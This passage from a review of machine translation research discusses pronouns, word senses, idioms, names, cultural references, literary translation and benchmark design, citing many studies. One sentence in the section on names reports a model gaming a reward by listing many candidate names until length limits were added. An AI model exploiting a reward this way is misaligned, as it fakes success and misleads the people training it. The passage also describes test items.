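The formality scores are harder to interpret than the pronoun scores. The larger EuroLLM scores highest of the four models on pronouns, but well below the smaller EuroLLM on formality in French, Polish and Russian. The test may explain some of this gap. To make the wrong translations, a program replaced the critical word with another from the same list, without checking that the result was grammatical. Either way, the table gives no evidence that formality improves automatically as models grow.

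Maka and colleagues also found that models can get a pronoun wrong because they draw too little on the noun it stands for. A language model contains many attention heads, components that control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it chooses the next one. The researchers trained a single head in the smaller EuroLLM to draw more on the German noun that the pronoun stands for. When the model could see only one previous sentence, its accuracy on ContraPro rose from 83.1% to 85.9%, and its BLEU score hardly changed. So the model had been getting some items wrong even though it had the noun it needed, and more facts about the world would not necessarily have helped.

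Larger models come close to a perfect score on an easier test for French. In one item, somebody has not been to the river for a while and says "It feels great to finally see it". French has two common words for a river, *rivière*, which is feminine, and *fleuve*, which is masculine, and the pronoun has to match whichever one the translator used in the sentence before. For Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, models did not score the versions by probability but simply named the one they considered correct. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, was right 90% of the time when it received only a simple request and 97% when it also had instructions to reason step by step. An older neural translation system, NLLB-200, managed 64%. (The instructions to reason did not help every model. GPT-4 fell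 from 94% to 88%.)

High scores on these tests mainly show that models now use the rest of the document, not that pronouns are a solved problem. The river item requires no knowledge of rivers. The system needs to find the noun and know its gender, and both are in the French sentence it has already seen. ContraPro is fairly similar. Knowing that bats can get tangled in hair may help with the item about the bat, but in many other items the previous sentence probably contains only one plausible noun.

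Choosing between word senses requires more knowledge. The DiBiMT test originally contained about 600 English examples for translation into five languages. The system produces its own translation and the test checks how it translated the ambiguous word, so this is not a contrastive test. Martelli and colleagues report that translation systems still struggle with ambiguous words, especially rare meanings like the one in the phrase about the hut. Man, Chen and colleagues, in *DMDTEval*, also find language models less satisfactory on texts from several subject areas, where the same word can mean different things. A model that usually chooses the most common sense will do well on most texts but badly on these.

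Gender is also still a weak point. WinoMT, a test set from 2019, consists of sentences that mention two people by occupation and reveal the gender of one of them with a pronoun. One such sentence might be "The electrician called the customer because she had finished the repair". A translator working into Spanish should write *la electricista*, because the electrician is more likely than the customer to have done the repair. Some sentences fit gender stereotypes about jobs and others contradict them, so a system that relies on stereotypes does better on the first group.

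*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* examines the probabilities behind such choices. Ideally, a system would be almost certain of the gender when the sentence settles it, and give both genders equal probability when it doesn't. The systems in the study, including some whose developers had tried to remove bias, were too uncertain when the sentence settled the gender and favored one gender too much when it didn't. Later that year, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, still listed gender among the things the best systems struggle with in particular language pairs.

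### Knowledge or word association?

A system can choose the right word by association rather than knowledge. "Revolution" probably occurs near words for protesters more often than near words for councilmen, so a system that relied on such associations might write *elles* in Winograd's second sentence without any knowledge of what councils do. To find out which a system uses, a tester has to change the sentence so that knowledge and association lead to different answers.

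Pairs of sentences like Winograd's are good tests of world knowledge if the word that changes has no obvious connection with either noun. In a widely used example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it is too large" or "because it is too small". Either object can be large or small, so word associations help little, and the reader has to think about which object goes into which. In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to use a different pronoun in each sentence.

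Davis (2020), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, tested how Google Translate and DeepL translated 37 such pairs into French. Google Translate used the same pronoun for both sentences in 33 pairs, so it got one right and the other wrong. It got both pronouns right in three pairs. In the remaining pair, it chose the right pronoun once and avoided the other by writing *mais sans succès*, "but without success", which is also a correct translation. It therefore got 41 of 74 sentences right (55%), but only 4 of 37 pairs (11%). The count by pairs is the better measure, because a system that never changes its pronoun gets half the sentences right without showing any sign of understanding them. DeepL also got four pairs right. In both sentences about the councilmen, both systems translated the pronoun as if it referred to the women.

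Davis also swapped the people in many of the sentences. If fathers can't lift their daughters "because they were too weak", "they" refers to the fathers, but if the reason is "too heavy", it refers to the daughters. Both systems wrote *elles* in both cases, and *ils* in both cases when the sentences were about mothers and sons instead. The systems were apparently matching the pronoun to the children, or just to the last people in the sentence, regardless of the reason. On a pair about friends who had studied hard for a test, DeepL failed when the men's names came first and succeeded when the women's names came first. If Davis had tried only the second order, DeepL would have appeared to understand why people do well in tests.

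In *Wino-X*, Emelin and Sennrich (2021) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They took English pairs like the one about the trophy and made two translations of each sentence into German, French or Russian that differ in the critical pronoun. The German part alone has 3,774 items. Every system they tested scored between 49.6% and 51.1%, about what guessing would give. Bilingual people scored 84–88% on samples of 100 items, and some of their errors may come from mistakes in the test, because its translations were generated automatically.

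To find the cause, they compared the probability of the correct pronoun in each sentence with and without the deciding word, such as "large" or "small". On average, removing that word made little more difference than removing any other, so the systems were making little use of it. The systems favoured pronouns that occurred more often in the training data. Extra training on balanced examples cut the preference for particular genders by over 70% in German and Russian, but accuracy rose by at most 3.2%.

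*The Box is in the Pen*, a 2020 paper by He, Wang and colleagues, extends the method from pronouns to ambiguous words and sentence structures in translation from Chinese into English. Its test suite, named after Bar-Hillel's example, has 1,200 items written by hand, each with a right and a wrong translation. In one item, a school requires its students to bring school bags, and the Chinese verb can mean either to carry on one's back or to recite from memory. The words "school" and "students" suggest reciting, but only carrying makes sense for a bag. No neural translation system tested chose correctly more than 60.1% of the time, and none got every sentence sharing an ambiguity right in more than 31% of cases.

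These results describe systems from 2020 and 2021, so they don't establish a limit on what current models can do. Repeating the old tests wouldn't establish one either, because the sentences have been online for years and a current model may have seen them, with the answers, during training. New pairs would be better evidence, especially with the names and nouns swapped as Davis did. It would be hard to attribute a model's success to word association if it changed its pronoun every time the deciding fact changed and never when only the names did.

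*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (November 2026) also tests knowledge against association. It describes giving models a definition that conflicts with a word's normal meaning, as if "programmer" were the name of a fruit, and then asking for a translation. A model that relies on association should translate the word as usual. Across GPT-5.5 and four smaller open models, 75% of the translations used the new meaning and 19% used the ordinary one. Larger open models used the new meaning almost every time.

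The models still sometimes used a word's ordinary meaning, particularly when the word was common. They used the new definition for 71% of common words and 79% of rare ones. They also followed it more often when it was presented as a plain dictionary entry than as a rule in a language game. So these models can set aside a strong association when the prompt instructs them to, which the systems that Davis tested showed little sign of doing. But the prompt gave them the definition, whereas in the councilmen example the model has to supply the relevant fact itself and recognize that the pronoun depends on it.

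## What must a translator know to handle idioms, names and cultural references?

A translator can understand every word of a sentence and still get it wrong by translating it literally. The Chinese saying *shuō Cáo Cāo, Cáo Cāo dào* means, word for word, "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives". Cao Cao was a warlord who died in the year 220. Chinese speakers use the saying when someone they have just mentioned turns up, so an English translator will normally write "speak of the devil".

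To translate the saying about Cao Cao, the translator has to know how people use the whole phrase, which can't be worked out from the separate words, whereas Bar-Hillel's "pen" requires a choice between dictionary meanings. The right translation of a book title can depend on what a foreign publisher chose to call the book, which may have even less to do with the title's words. Some phrases are clear and easy to translate but lose their effect because the new readers don't share the associations that gave the original its point.

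### Idioms

To translate an idiom, a translator first has to notice that the writer doesn't mean it literally. The Chinese saying "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives" is normally used when someone appears while being talked about, but in a novel about the wars of his time, Cao Cao might really ride into camp while the soldiers are discussing him. The translator then has to work out the idiom's conventional meaning. The scene may be enough to explain the saying about Cao Cao. Another Chinese phrase describes a person who "eats soft, not hard", meaning that the person gives way to coaxing but not to pressure, but a translator who has never met it can do little more than guess at that meaning.

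The translator needs to know which idioms exist in the target language as well as what the source idiom means. English has its own idiom for the arrival of Cao Cao, but no obvious one for the person who eats soft. For the second, Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, give a paraphrase as the reference translation, "amenable to coaxing but not coercion". A literal translation works if both languages have the same idiom, as with "break the ice" and the French *briser la glace*. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) explains that languages in contact sometimes borrow idioms word for word, and that related languages can inherit them from a common ancestor, but that this is rare.

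Language models still get many idioms wrong. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) checked 900 translations by nine systems of texts from news, Wikipedia, social media and the wider web. GPT-4 did best but still made errors in 28% of cases. When the systems erred, they translated the idiom literally, got its meaning wrong, conveyed only part of its meaning, or left it out.

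Literal translation seems to be the main problem when fairly competent models translate figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti and colleagues (2026) manually checked 100 translations from each of three models. GPT-4.1 translated literally in 43 and shifted the meaning in some other way in 7. Atlas-Chat-9B translated literally in 41 and shifted the meaning in 27. The smallest model, jais-family-590m, translated literally in only 18, but this doesn't indicate skill, because 59 of its outputs contained invented material.

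*G-IdiomAlign* (2026) describes a test that makes the last step easier by having the model pick the matching idiom in another language from a list. One of the wrong options is a literal translation. Most wrong answers were this literal option, especially in languages with less training data. Since the right idiom was on the list, these mistakes can't all come from failing to come up with an equivalent. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the literal option less often in thinking mode, where it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This reasoning adds no new facts, so DeepSeek must already have had some of the knowledge it needed and failed to use it. The smaller Qwen3-8B also improved, but mainly on other kinds of mistake.

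Automatic scoring often fails to detect literal translations of idioms, and may even favor them. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* tested programs that score a translation without a reference translation, and found that most rated literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones. The bias was strongest in older measures and smaller models. Developers who use such a program to choose between drafts may therefore pick the wrong ones.

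Measures that do use a reference aren't reliable here either. Han and colleagues collected 7,959 Chinese sentences containing idioms, slang and other culture-bound expressions, and compared automatic scores with people's judgements of whether a translation had conveyed the expression. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), BLEU reached 0.30 and COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with a human reference, reached 0.45. In one example, a correct translation containing "nepotism" scored badly because the rest of its wording differed from the reference. Another translation, which rendered "eats soft, not hard" as "better to persuasion than force", scored well although the annotators had marked it as an error. Their judgement seems harsh. The translation loses the point that force doesn't work on this person at all, but many readers would accept it. The low agreement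 between automatic scores and people's judgements may partly reflect close cases like this.

### Names and titles

The Italian title of J. D. Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*, after its main character. Conia, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *SemEval-2025 Task 2* that a word-for-word translation of an Italian question about the book would ask for the plot of "The Young Holden", which is good English but not a title English readers know. The French title, *L'attrape-cœurs*, means roughly "the heart-catcher", while the Spanish one, *El guardián entre el centeno*, is closer to the original and means "the guardian in the rye". Somebody chose the title for each country, and no rule would tell a translator which titles are nearly literal, so the translator has to know each one or look it up.

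SemEval is a yearly workshop where research teams test their systems on shared tasks. Conia and colleagues built their task from names in Wikidata, a free online database that includes the names of things in different languages. They kept only names whose French, German, Italian and Spanish versions had less than half their characters in common with the English name and its word-for-word translations. GPT-4 then wrote a short, simple question about each book, film, dish or place of worship, so that the name would be the only hard part. Native speakers translated the questions into ten languages and listed every version of the name they would accept. A system's score is the percentage of names for which it used an accepted version.

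Some teams let their systems use the correct Wikidata entry for each name. The other systems translated without it, as a translation service normally would. The table compares four of the systems.

| System | Help with the name | Names right | COMET score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, UAlberta team | None | 46.7% | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o, RAGthoven team | Retrieves information, without the correct entry | 45.3% | 91.7 |
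| Salt-Full-Pipeline | Finds the entry in Wikidata itself | 77.1% | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o, UAlberta team | Correct Wikidata entry | 88.1% | 95.0 |

With access to the right entry, GPT-4o got nearly twice as many names right, but its COMET score rose by only three points because COMET mostly measures the rest of the sentence, which was already fine. Yet a translated question about the plot of *The Catcher in the Rye* is useless to the person asking if it calls the book "The Young Holden."

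To benefit from looking a name up in Wikidata, a system must first recognise that the sentence contains a name and work out what it refers to, which itself depends partly on knowledge. The difficulty of doing this probably accounts for much of the difference between 77% and 88%. Even with the correct entries, the best system got only 89.1% of names right. Conia and colleagues explain that systems sometimes did not use the name in the entry because it looked so unlike the English one, and sometimes failed to adapt it to the grammar of the sentence.

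Looking up names helped most in the languages where the model did worst without it. According to SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard*, UAlberta's GPT-4o alone translated 57% of names correctly into Spanish and 25% into Thai. When given the correct entries for the names, it translated 89% and 90% correctly.

The test somewhat exaggerates the benefit. Every name in it has an entry in Wikidata, and the human translators saw the Wikidata names as hints, so a system that consults the same database has an advantage it wouldn't have with an obscure local dish. Conia and colleagues also chose the names for their difficulty, so GPT-4o's 47% is a poor guide to how well it translates names in ordinary text.

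A model can also fail to use a name it has learned. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) tested models on the same sentences without any lookup. GPT-5-mini got 33.9% of the names right, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, got 23.7%. But when a model translated the same sentence 128 times, the right name often appeared in at least one of the translations. A few of these may be lucky guesses, since a model that tries enough versions of a title will sometimes produce the right one by chance.

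Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on about 7,000 examples, none of which shared a name with the test. The model wrote its own translations and received a reward of 0.2 for a well-formed answer of reasonable length, plus 1 if it contained an accepted name. (Without the limits on form and length, a model learned to collect the reward by listing many possible names.) Qwen3-14B's score rose to 31.9%. Training it instead to imitate human translations of the same examples left the score almost unchanged, at 23.9%. Since neither kind of training supplied the names in the test, the improvement must come mostly from names the model had already learned. That is still far below what GPT-4o achieved with a database, so a model of this size would do better to look up most of these titles.

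### References that readers may not share

The blog post *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes an essay by Victoria Livingstone, who used to check translations between English and Spanish. She and a colleague once had to translate a televised notice about water pollution into Spanish. It began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies" and showed thousands of yellow ducks swirling about. The obvious translation, *patitos de hule*, is accurate. But her colleague, who came from Mexico City, pointed out that the rubber duck is an iconic toy in the United States, and found it bizarre as the central image of a Spanish notice. As Livingstone remembers it, they settled on *juguetes* ("toys").

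To reach that decision, the translators had to know what Americans associate with rubber ducks and which of those associations viewers of the Spanish version lack. They also had to decide what purpose the ducks served. If they were there to make pollution easy to picture, "toys" would be enough, and viewers could see the ducks on the screen anyway.

When Livingstone gave ChatGPT the sentence in 2025, it used *patitos de hule*, which she calls grammatically correct but uninspired. It did better with "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stands for Health Insurance Plan. Google Translate had once turned that phrase into *asma de la cadera*, "asthma of the hip", but ChatGPT treated HIP as a name and left it untranslated.

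Livingstone doesn't report telling ChatGPT about the video or the audience, so the ducks are not a fair test of what it can do. It is also uncertain whether "toys" was the better choice. That judgment rests on how the phrase sounded to one person from Mexico City, and Spanish speakers who grew up in the United States might have found the ducks natural.

Livingstone takes another example from an article in *The Observer* by the literary translator Daniel Hahn. In a French text Hahn was translating, one character asks another, "T'es fatigué, toi?" ("Are you tired?"). The spelling *fatigué*, rather than *fatiguée*, shows that the person addressed is male, and the informal *toi* shows that the two characters have become less formal with each other. "Are you tired?" conveys neither detail, because English has only one "you" and "tired" doesn't change with gender.

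An English translator could write "You tired?", which sounds familiar but doesn't show that anything has changed. "Tired, mate?" would suggest both that the listener is a man and that the two are on familiar terms, but it would make the speaker sound British or Australian. The translator could also show the change another way, such as by having the characters start using first names at this point. In Livingstone's account, Hahn argues that a translator has to interpret the phrase and decide which parts matter most. This is the reverse of the problem with *tu* and *vous*, because here the French provides information that English has no ready way to express.

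*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of cultural references on a larger scale. About twenty systems translated sentences from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and *The Great Gatsby* in twelve directions, such as Japanese to English. Each sentence contained at least one culture-specific item. GPT-5-nano scored the translations from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fidelity to the source and naturalness in the target language. The strongest models, among them Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged a little over 5.

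Geographical and ecological terms, which usually have an established equivalent, were the easiest, with an average score of 5.03 for getting the meaning right in context. Social customs scored 4.58. Language symbols, Yuan and colleagues' term for abstract expressions whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts, scored lowest at 4.39.

These scores are only a rough guide. GPT-5-nano agreed with human assessors about as well as the assessors agreed with each other, but Yuan and colleagues left out the cases where the two assessors had disagreed most. The novels are also classics with several translations, which the models may well have seen in training. If so, the scores are probably too high.

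Yuan and colleagues also asked some of the models multiple-choice questions about how to translate each item. Qwen2.5-72B scored 5.11 for contextual accuracy on sentences where it had answered every question correctly, and 4.52 on the rest, so knowledge helps. But the models still produced a fair number of poor translations of items they had answered correctly. The multiple-choice format may explain part of this, because it is easier to recognise a good translation in a list than to produce one. Still, the result fits what Zhou and colleagues found with names.

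### Who the translation is for

Even when a translator knows what a cultural reference means, the best translation can depend on what the reader wants from the text. In one example that Yuan and colleagues use to explain their scoring, a man walks ten *li* (a *li* is a Chinese unit of about half a kilometre). They prefer the translation "about five kilometers", which would suit a walking guide. In a novel set in imperial China, "ten li" might be better, since the reader only needs to know that it was a decent walk and "kilometers" would sound modern.

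Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of a translation's purpose by giving models different instructions. In one, they asked for a "communicative" translation, which is natural and culturally appropriate for its readers. In another, they asked for a "semantic" translation, which keeps to the meaning of the source and avoids paraphrase. The table shows how GPT-4o's scores changed.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Fidelity | Naturalness |
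|---|---|---|
| None | 5.10 | 4.61 |
| Communicative | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| Semantic | 5.18 | 4.52 |

The model's knowledge was the same each time. Whether 4.94 for both qualities is better than 5.18 and 4.52 depends on what the client wants. DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't follow this pattern. Its translations lost 0.35 points of fidelity under the communicative instruction and didn't become any more natural.

Without an instruction, most models' translations resembled their semantic versions more than their communicative ones. ChatGPT's literal *patitos de hule* fits this default. A service can ask users about the translation's purpose and readers, or let them include these details in the request. If it accepts only the source text, it has to apply the same policy to everyone.

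### The literary translators' objection

Hahn and Livingstone conclude from cases like these that translation takes judgement as well as knowledge. Someone who knows everything about French pronouns still has to decide whether, at this point in the story, the change from formal to informal matters more than the rhythm of the line. Livingstone also applies to translation the writer Ted Chiang's argument that a work of art consists of a vast number of choices, including small ones. She argues that a language model doesn't make these choices as an author or a painter does, and she suspects that AI translations of novels will be literal or superficially competent, with the style flattened.

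Knowledge doesn't seem to settle these translation choices. Two translators who know the same things can produce different versions of a novel, and no database could show that one of them is correct. But it doesn't follow that machines must make the choices badly. However a model works internally, it produces one version of each sentence, and readers can compare that version with a person's without knowing which is which.

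In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) compared AI translations of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels with published English translations. They chose translations published in 2025 or 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. A chain of agents using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 drafted, reviewed and revised the AI versions. Fifteen keen readers each read the openings of two novels, about 8,000 words per novel, in both versions. After a day's break, they compared the same text side by side in passages of around 300 words.

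Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, which could easily be chance. On the shorter passages, they chose it 522 times out of 772 (68%), a statistically significant difference. The AI versions were more uneven, and readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages, against 12% of the human ones. Yet when asked which excerpt was the machine's, they were right only 17 times out of 30. They tended to assume that the version they preferred was the human one.

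Some of the readers' comments concern the kinds of choice that Hahn and Livingstone have in mind. The AI translation of a Marc Levy novel kept *manu militari*, a Latin phrase that French speakers use to mean "by force". A reader found it out of place and preferred the published translation, "Roughly shoved by a man in uniform". In another passage, readers preferred the AI's "bento containers", which kept the Japanese detail, to the human translator's "plastic containers".

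*Workflow matters*, published in the journal *Target*, is more favourable to AI. It compares professional translations of literary texts with those of two systems that divide the work among several AI agents. Experts found both systems about as accurate as the professionals, and in blind evaluations people often preferred the AI versions, particularly for their fluency. One system wrote more poetically than the other but occasionally added things that weren't in the original, which readers who don't know the original might well enjoy.

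Ferstler and colleagues' study has a similar limitation, because its readers judged the English texts without comparing them with the source. If a translation of "T'es fatigué, toi?" had lost the new intimacy between the characters, the readers could not have known. Their preferences can't show that an AI translation reflects the right considerations, but they are evidence against the prediction that readers will find AI translation flat. For one of the novels, *Hooked*, the two readers chose the AI version in 88% of passages.

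The two readers of each novel also often disagreed, preferring the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. They agreed much more often, about 80% of the time, on passages where both saw a clear difference in quality. So some of the human translators' advantage is probably good craft that most readers recognise, and some of what remains is a matter of taste, where no human or machine could satisfy everybody.

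## How often does translation need knowledge from outside the text?

The councilmen, the rubber ducks and *The Catcher in the Rye* show that a translator sometimes needs facts the text doesn't state, but people picked those examples because they are difficult. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences come up in ordinary writing. Researchers have since measured how often a translator needs to see more than one sentence, which is a slightly different question. According to *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023), the frequency of such cases in standard collections of text was still unknown, and probably low.

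### Sentences that need the rest of the document

The simplest way to count is to show people single sentences and ask whether they could translate them. Castilho, Popović and Way (2020), in *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, did this with 300 English sentences, 100 each from *Alice in Wonderland*, subtitles and online reviews. One of their illustrations is "I put it in my car", which a translator into many languages can't translate without knowing the gender of whatever "it" is. Speakers of 18 languages said whether they could translate each sentence confidently, meaning well enough to publish the result. A sentence counted as a problem if more than 40% of them said no.

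About a third of the sentences counted as problems. The researchers then showed 95 of these again, each with the two sentences before it, and 22 still counted as problems.

A third seems high, and the method explains some of it. A sentence could count as a problem even if most respondents were happy with it, and only 1–2% of the sentences were a problem for more than 80% of respondents. Some people said no because the English was badly written or they didn't know a word, rather than because context was missing. For the last 22 sentences, bad English, unknown words and technical terms made up about two thirds of the reasons, and a translator with a good dictionary could deal with some of those.

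A program can also do the counting. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) compares the probability that a translation model gives to each word of a correct translation with and without the preceding sentences:

gain = log [ P(word | source, context) ÷ P(word | source) ]

If the model gives the German pronoun *Sie* a probability of 0.2 without the previous sentence and 0.8 with it, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. If the context makes no difference, the gain is zero. The researchers examined the words with the largest gains to see what kinds of choice depend on context, then wrote programs to find those kinds of choice in TED talks translated from English into 14 languages.

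One kind is ellipsis, where the writer leaves out words that the reader can supply, as in "They know what society is going to be like. I don't." Turkish has no natural way to leave out the second "know", so the translator has to find the verb in the previous sentence. The program marked 4.5% of the English sentences for ellipsis. The share of translations affected is at most that and probably lower, because native speakers found only 26% of the ellipsis tags correct in Korean and 78% in Chinese, with the other languages they checked in between. How often the other kinds of choice arise depends heavily on the target language. Japanese, for example, has many more words that depend on formality than languages that only distinguish two forms of "you".

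### Facts that the document doesn't contain

Unlike these two studies, a study of translation from English into Brazilian Portuguese separates facts in the document from facts outside it. For *DELA Corpus*, Castilho, Cavalheiro Camargo and colleagues (2021) collected 60 English documents, and three annotators marked every point that a translator couldn't settle from the sentence alone, such as the gender of a speaker or the meaning of an ambiguous word. In *How Much Context Span is Enough?*, Castilho (2022) then looked for the shortest context that would settle each one. There were 1,353 of these points in 3,710 sentences, though one sentence can contain several.

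| Where the deciding information was | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sentences | 905 | 66.9% |
| Later sentences | 300 | 22.2% |
| Earlier and later sentences together, or either | 53 | 3.9% |
| The document as a whole | 80 | 5.9% |
| Outside the document | 15 | 1.1% |

Translation needed knowledge from outside the text 15 times in 3,710 sentences, or about once in every 250. Twelve of the 15 cases came from the news articles, where the rate was about one in 50 sentences. The reviews, medical texts and parliamentary speeches had none. Nine of the cases involved ambiguous words, four involved technical terms and two involved gender.

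The annotators looked for texts that would be hard for machines, so these are not natural frequencies. They searched for reviews of products with ambiguous names, such as "plant" and "ship". They used a website to generate two stories so that they could add ambiguities, and they edited some of the other texts, for example by replacing a product's name with "it". These choices probably raised the number of problems that can be solved from the document more than the number that can't.

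The 1.1% figure leaves out choices that need only ordinary world knowledge, because the annotators marked a point only if they couldn't settle it within the sentence. "The inkstand was in the pen" would not count, since anyone who knows the size of an inkstand can settle it at once. Bar-Hillel pointed out that people use such knowledge without noticing. The figure is therefore closer to the share of difficult choices that need more than ordinary world knowledge and a reading of the whole document.

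A survey of people probably can't avoid this, because people can't set aside what they know about inkstands. The probability method might do better. *When Does Translation Require Context?* notes that anything can count as context, so a researcher could supply an encyclopedia entry instead of the previous sentence and see which words become more probable. But a model that had learned the fact in training would show no gain. The method would therefore count the facts that one model lacks, which is useful for improving that model but doesn't answer Bar-Hillel's question.

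### Why rare cases matter

Even if few sentences need outside knowledge, a long text can contain several errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 sentence in 200 needs outside knowledge and that the system guesses right half the time. It then makes this kind of error in 1 sentence in 400. The chance that an article of 40 sentences has at least one such error is 1 − (399/400)^40, or about 9.5%. A novel of 5,000 sentences has 12.5 on average. The table adds two better systems and keeps the rate of sentences that need outside knowledge at 1 in 200.

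| Share of these sentences the system gets right | Articles with at least one error | Average errors in the novel | Chance that the novel has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 12.5 | about 4 in a million |
| 90% | 2.0% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.25 | 78% |

The calculation assumes that errors in different sentences are independent. But real errors cluster, because a system that gets a character's gender wrong on page 3 may repeat the mistake. At the same average error rate, more texts would then have no errors, and the texts with errors would have more of them.

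This also helps explain why Bar-Hillel wanted a post-editor even if the difficult sentences were rare. Someone removing the 12 or 13 errors from the novel doesn't know where they are, so they have to check all 5,000 sentences. If the system improves until only two or three errors remain, the novel is much better, but checking it takes about as long.

Errors this rare barely change an average score. If one sentence in 400 contains such an error, and the error lowers that sentence's score by 40 points out of 100, the average falls by a tenth of a point.

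### The dispute over human parity in 2018

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English, meaning roughly that assessors rated its translations as highly as people's. Two groups soon challenged the claim, largely because of how the assessors had seen the sentences. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) explains that Microsoft's assessors saw the sentences in random order, so they judged each one without the rest of the article. The system also translated each sentence in isolation. The human translators had used the wider context, but the test gave them no credit for doing so.

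An example from the DELA corpus shows how a wrong translation can pass this kind of test. Three commercial systems translated "And thanks for the case" into Portuguese. One used a word for a police case, one a pencil case and one a box, and all three made the speaker a man. An assessor who sees only that sentence has to accept all the translations, but they are all wrong, because in the original document a woman is talking about a phone case.

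Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the effect directly. According to Castilho and colleagues, who summarise the dispute in their paper on context, professional translators ranked human and machine translations of the same kind of news, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. They clearly preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents, but found it harder to tell the two apart when they saw single sentences. *Attaining the Unattainable?* also reports a new evaluation, in which assessors worked through the articles in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging.

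So Microsoft's result may well have been right about isolated sentences, but it didn't support a claim about translating news, because people read whole articles. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that judging single sentences may be enough for poor systems, whose mistakes are visible anyway, but becomes inadequate as systems improve.

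In 2019, WMT began showing assessors sentences in their original order for some language pairs. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) found this only a partial solution. In one version, assessors still saw one sentence at a time, so they could have forgotten earlier details and could not see the sentences that followed.

Even an assessor with the whole document can only catch errors that the document reveals or that the assessor already knows about. An English reader who has never heard of *The Catcher in the Rye* might see nothing wrong with an article that calls it "The Young Holden". Evaluating whole documents was an improvement, but it is better at exposing systems that fail to use context from earlier paragraphs than systems that lack a fact about the world.

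### Easy tests

Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, observe that sentences which need context are rare in test sets, and that this makes average scores less useful. They wrote a program that uses hand-written grammatical rules to pick such sentences out of existing documents.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, give an idea of how much an average can hide. They had the model Qwen3-8B translate the same English sentences into German with and without the surrounding text. The average COMET scores were 86.13 and 86.12, which would suggest that context is worthless. But context improved some translations a lot and made others worse. When the researchers took the better of the two versions for each sentence, the average rose to 87.17. (Some of that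 gain would appear with any two drafts, because the better of two is on average better than either, so it isn't all due to context.)

Training has the same difficulty. Cohere found that an early version of its translation model already translated more than 90% of its training documents without major errors, so it had little to learn from them. *North Small Translate* describes how the developers had the model translate each document, checked the translations for mistakes with a second model, and removed the documents that were too easy.

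WMT25 made its test harder in a similar way. Kocmi and colleagues used a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how well systems will translate it. They scored every paragraph with this model, averaged the scores for each document, kept the hardest documents, and removed by hand any that were hard only because the text was garbled. They did this for news, speech and social media, but had too little material to do it for the other types of text. For English news, they also used only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events.

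Selecting difficult text automatically probably does little to find sentences like Bar-Hillel's. His story about the toy box consists of short, common words, and there is no obvious reason why a program that looks for difficult text would select it. Averaging over the paragraphs makes a single such sentence in a plain article even harder to detect. The organisers had also chosen types of text that assessors without specialist knowledge could judge, so the test was unlikely to contain many obscure facts. Speech was the hardest type, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes, and fiction was the easiest.

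### HardMTBench

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out to test specialised knowledge more directly in *HardMTBench*. They started with FLORES-200, a widely used general test with short, news-style sentences. An LLM judge scored all 22 systems they ran on its Chinese-to-English part between 87.3 and 95.1 out of 100, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

They began with 108,554 pairs of Chinese and English texts, removed everyday subjects such as shopping and dining, and filtered out faulty pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the rest into 12 domains, including finance, law, gaming and history. It also gave each pair a score from 0 to 100 for how much specialised knowledge it involves (D) and how difficult it is to translate (F). A third score (T) measures how many technical terms the text has for its length. The three make up a hardness score:

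H = 0.4D + 0.4F + 0.2T

For example, a text with scores of 80, 60 and 80 has a hardness of 32 + 24 + 16 = 72, which is about the average for the finished test. Li and colleagues took the 833 or 834 hardest texts in each domain, for a total of 10,000. Each text can be used to test translation in both directions.

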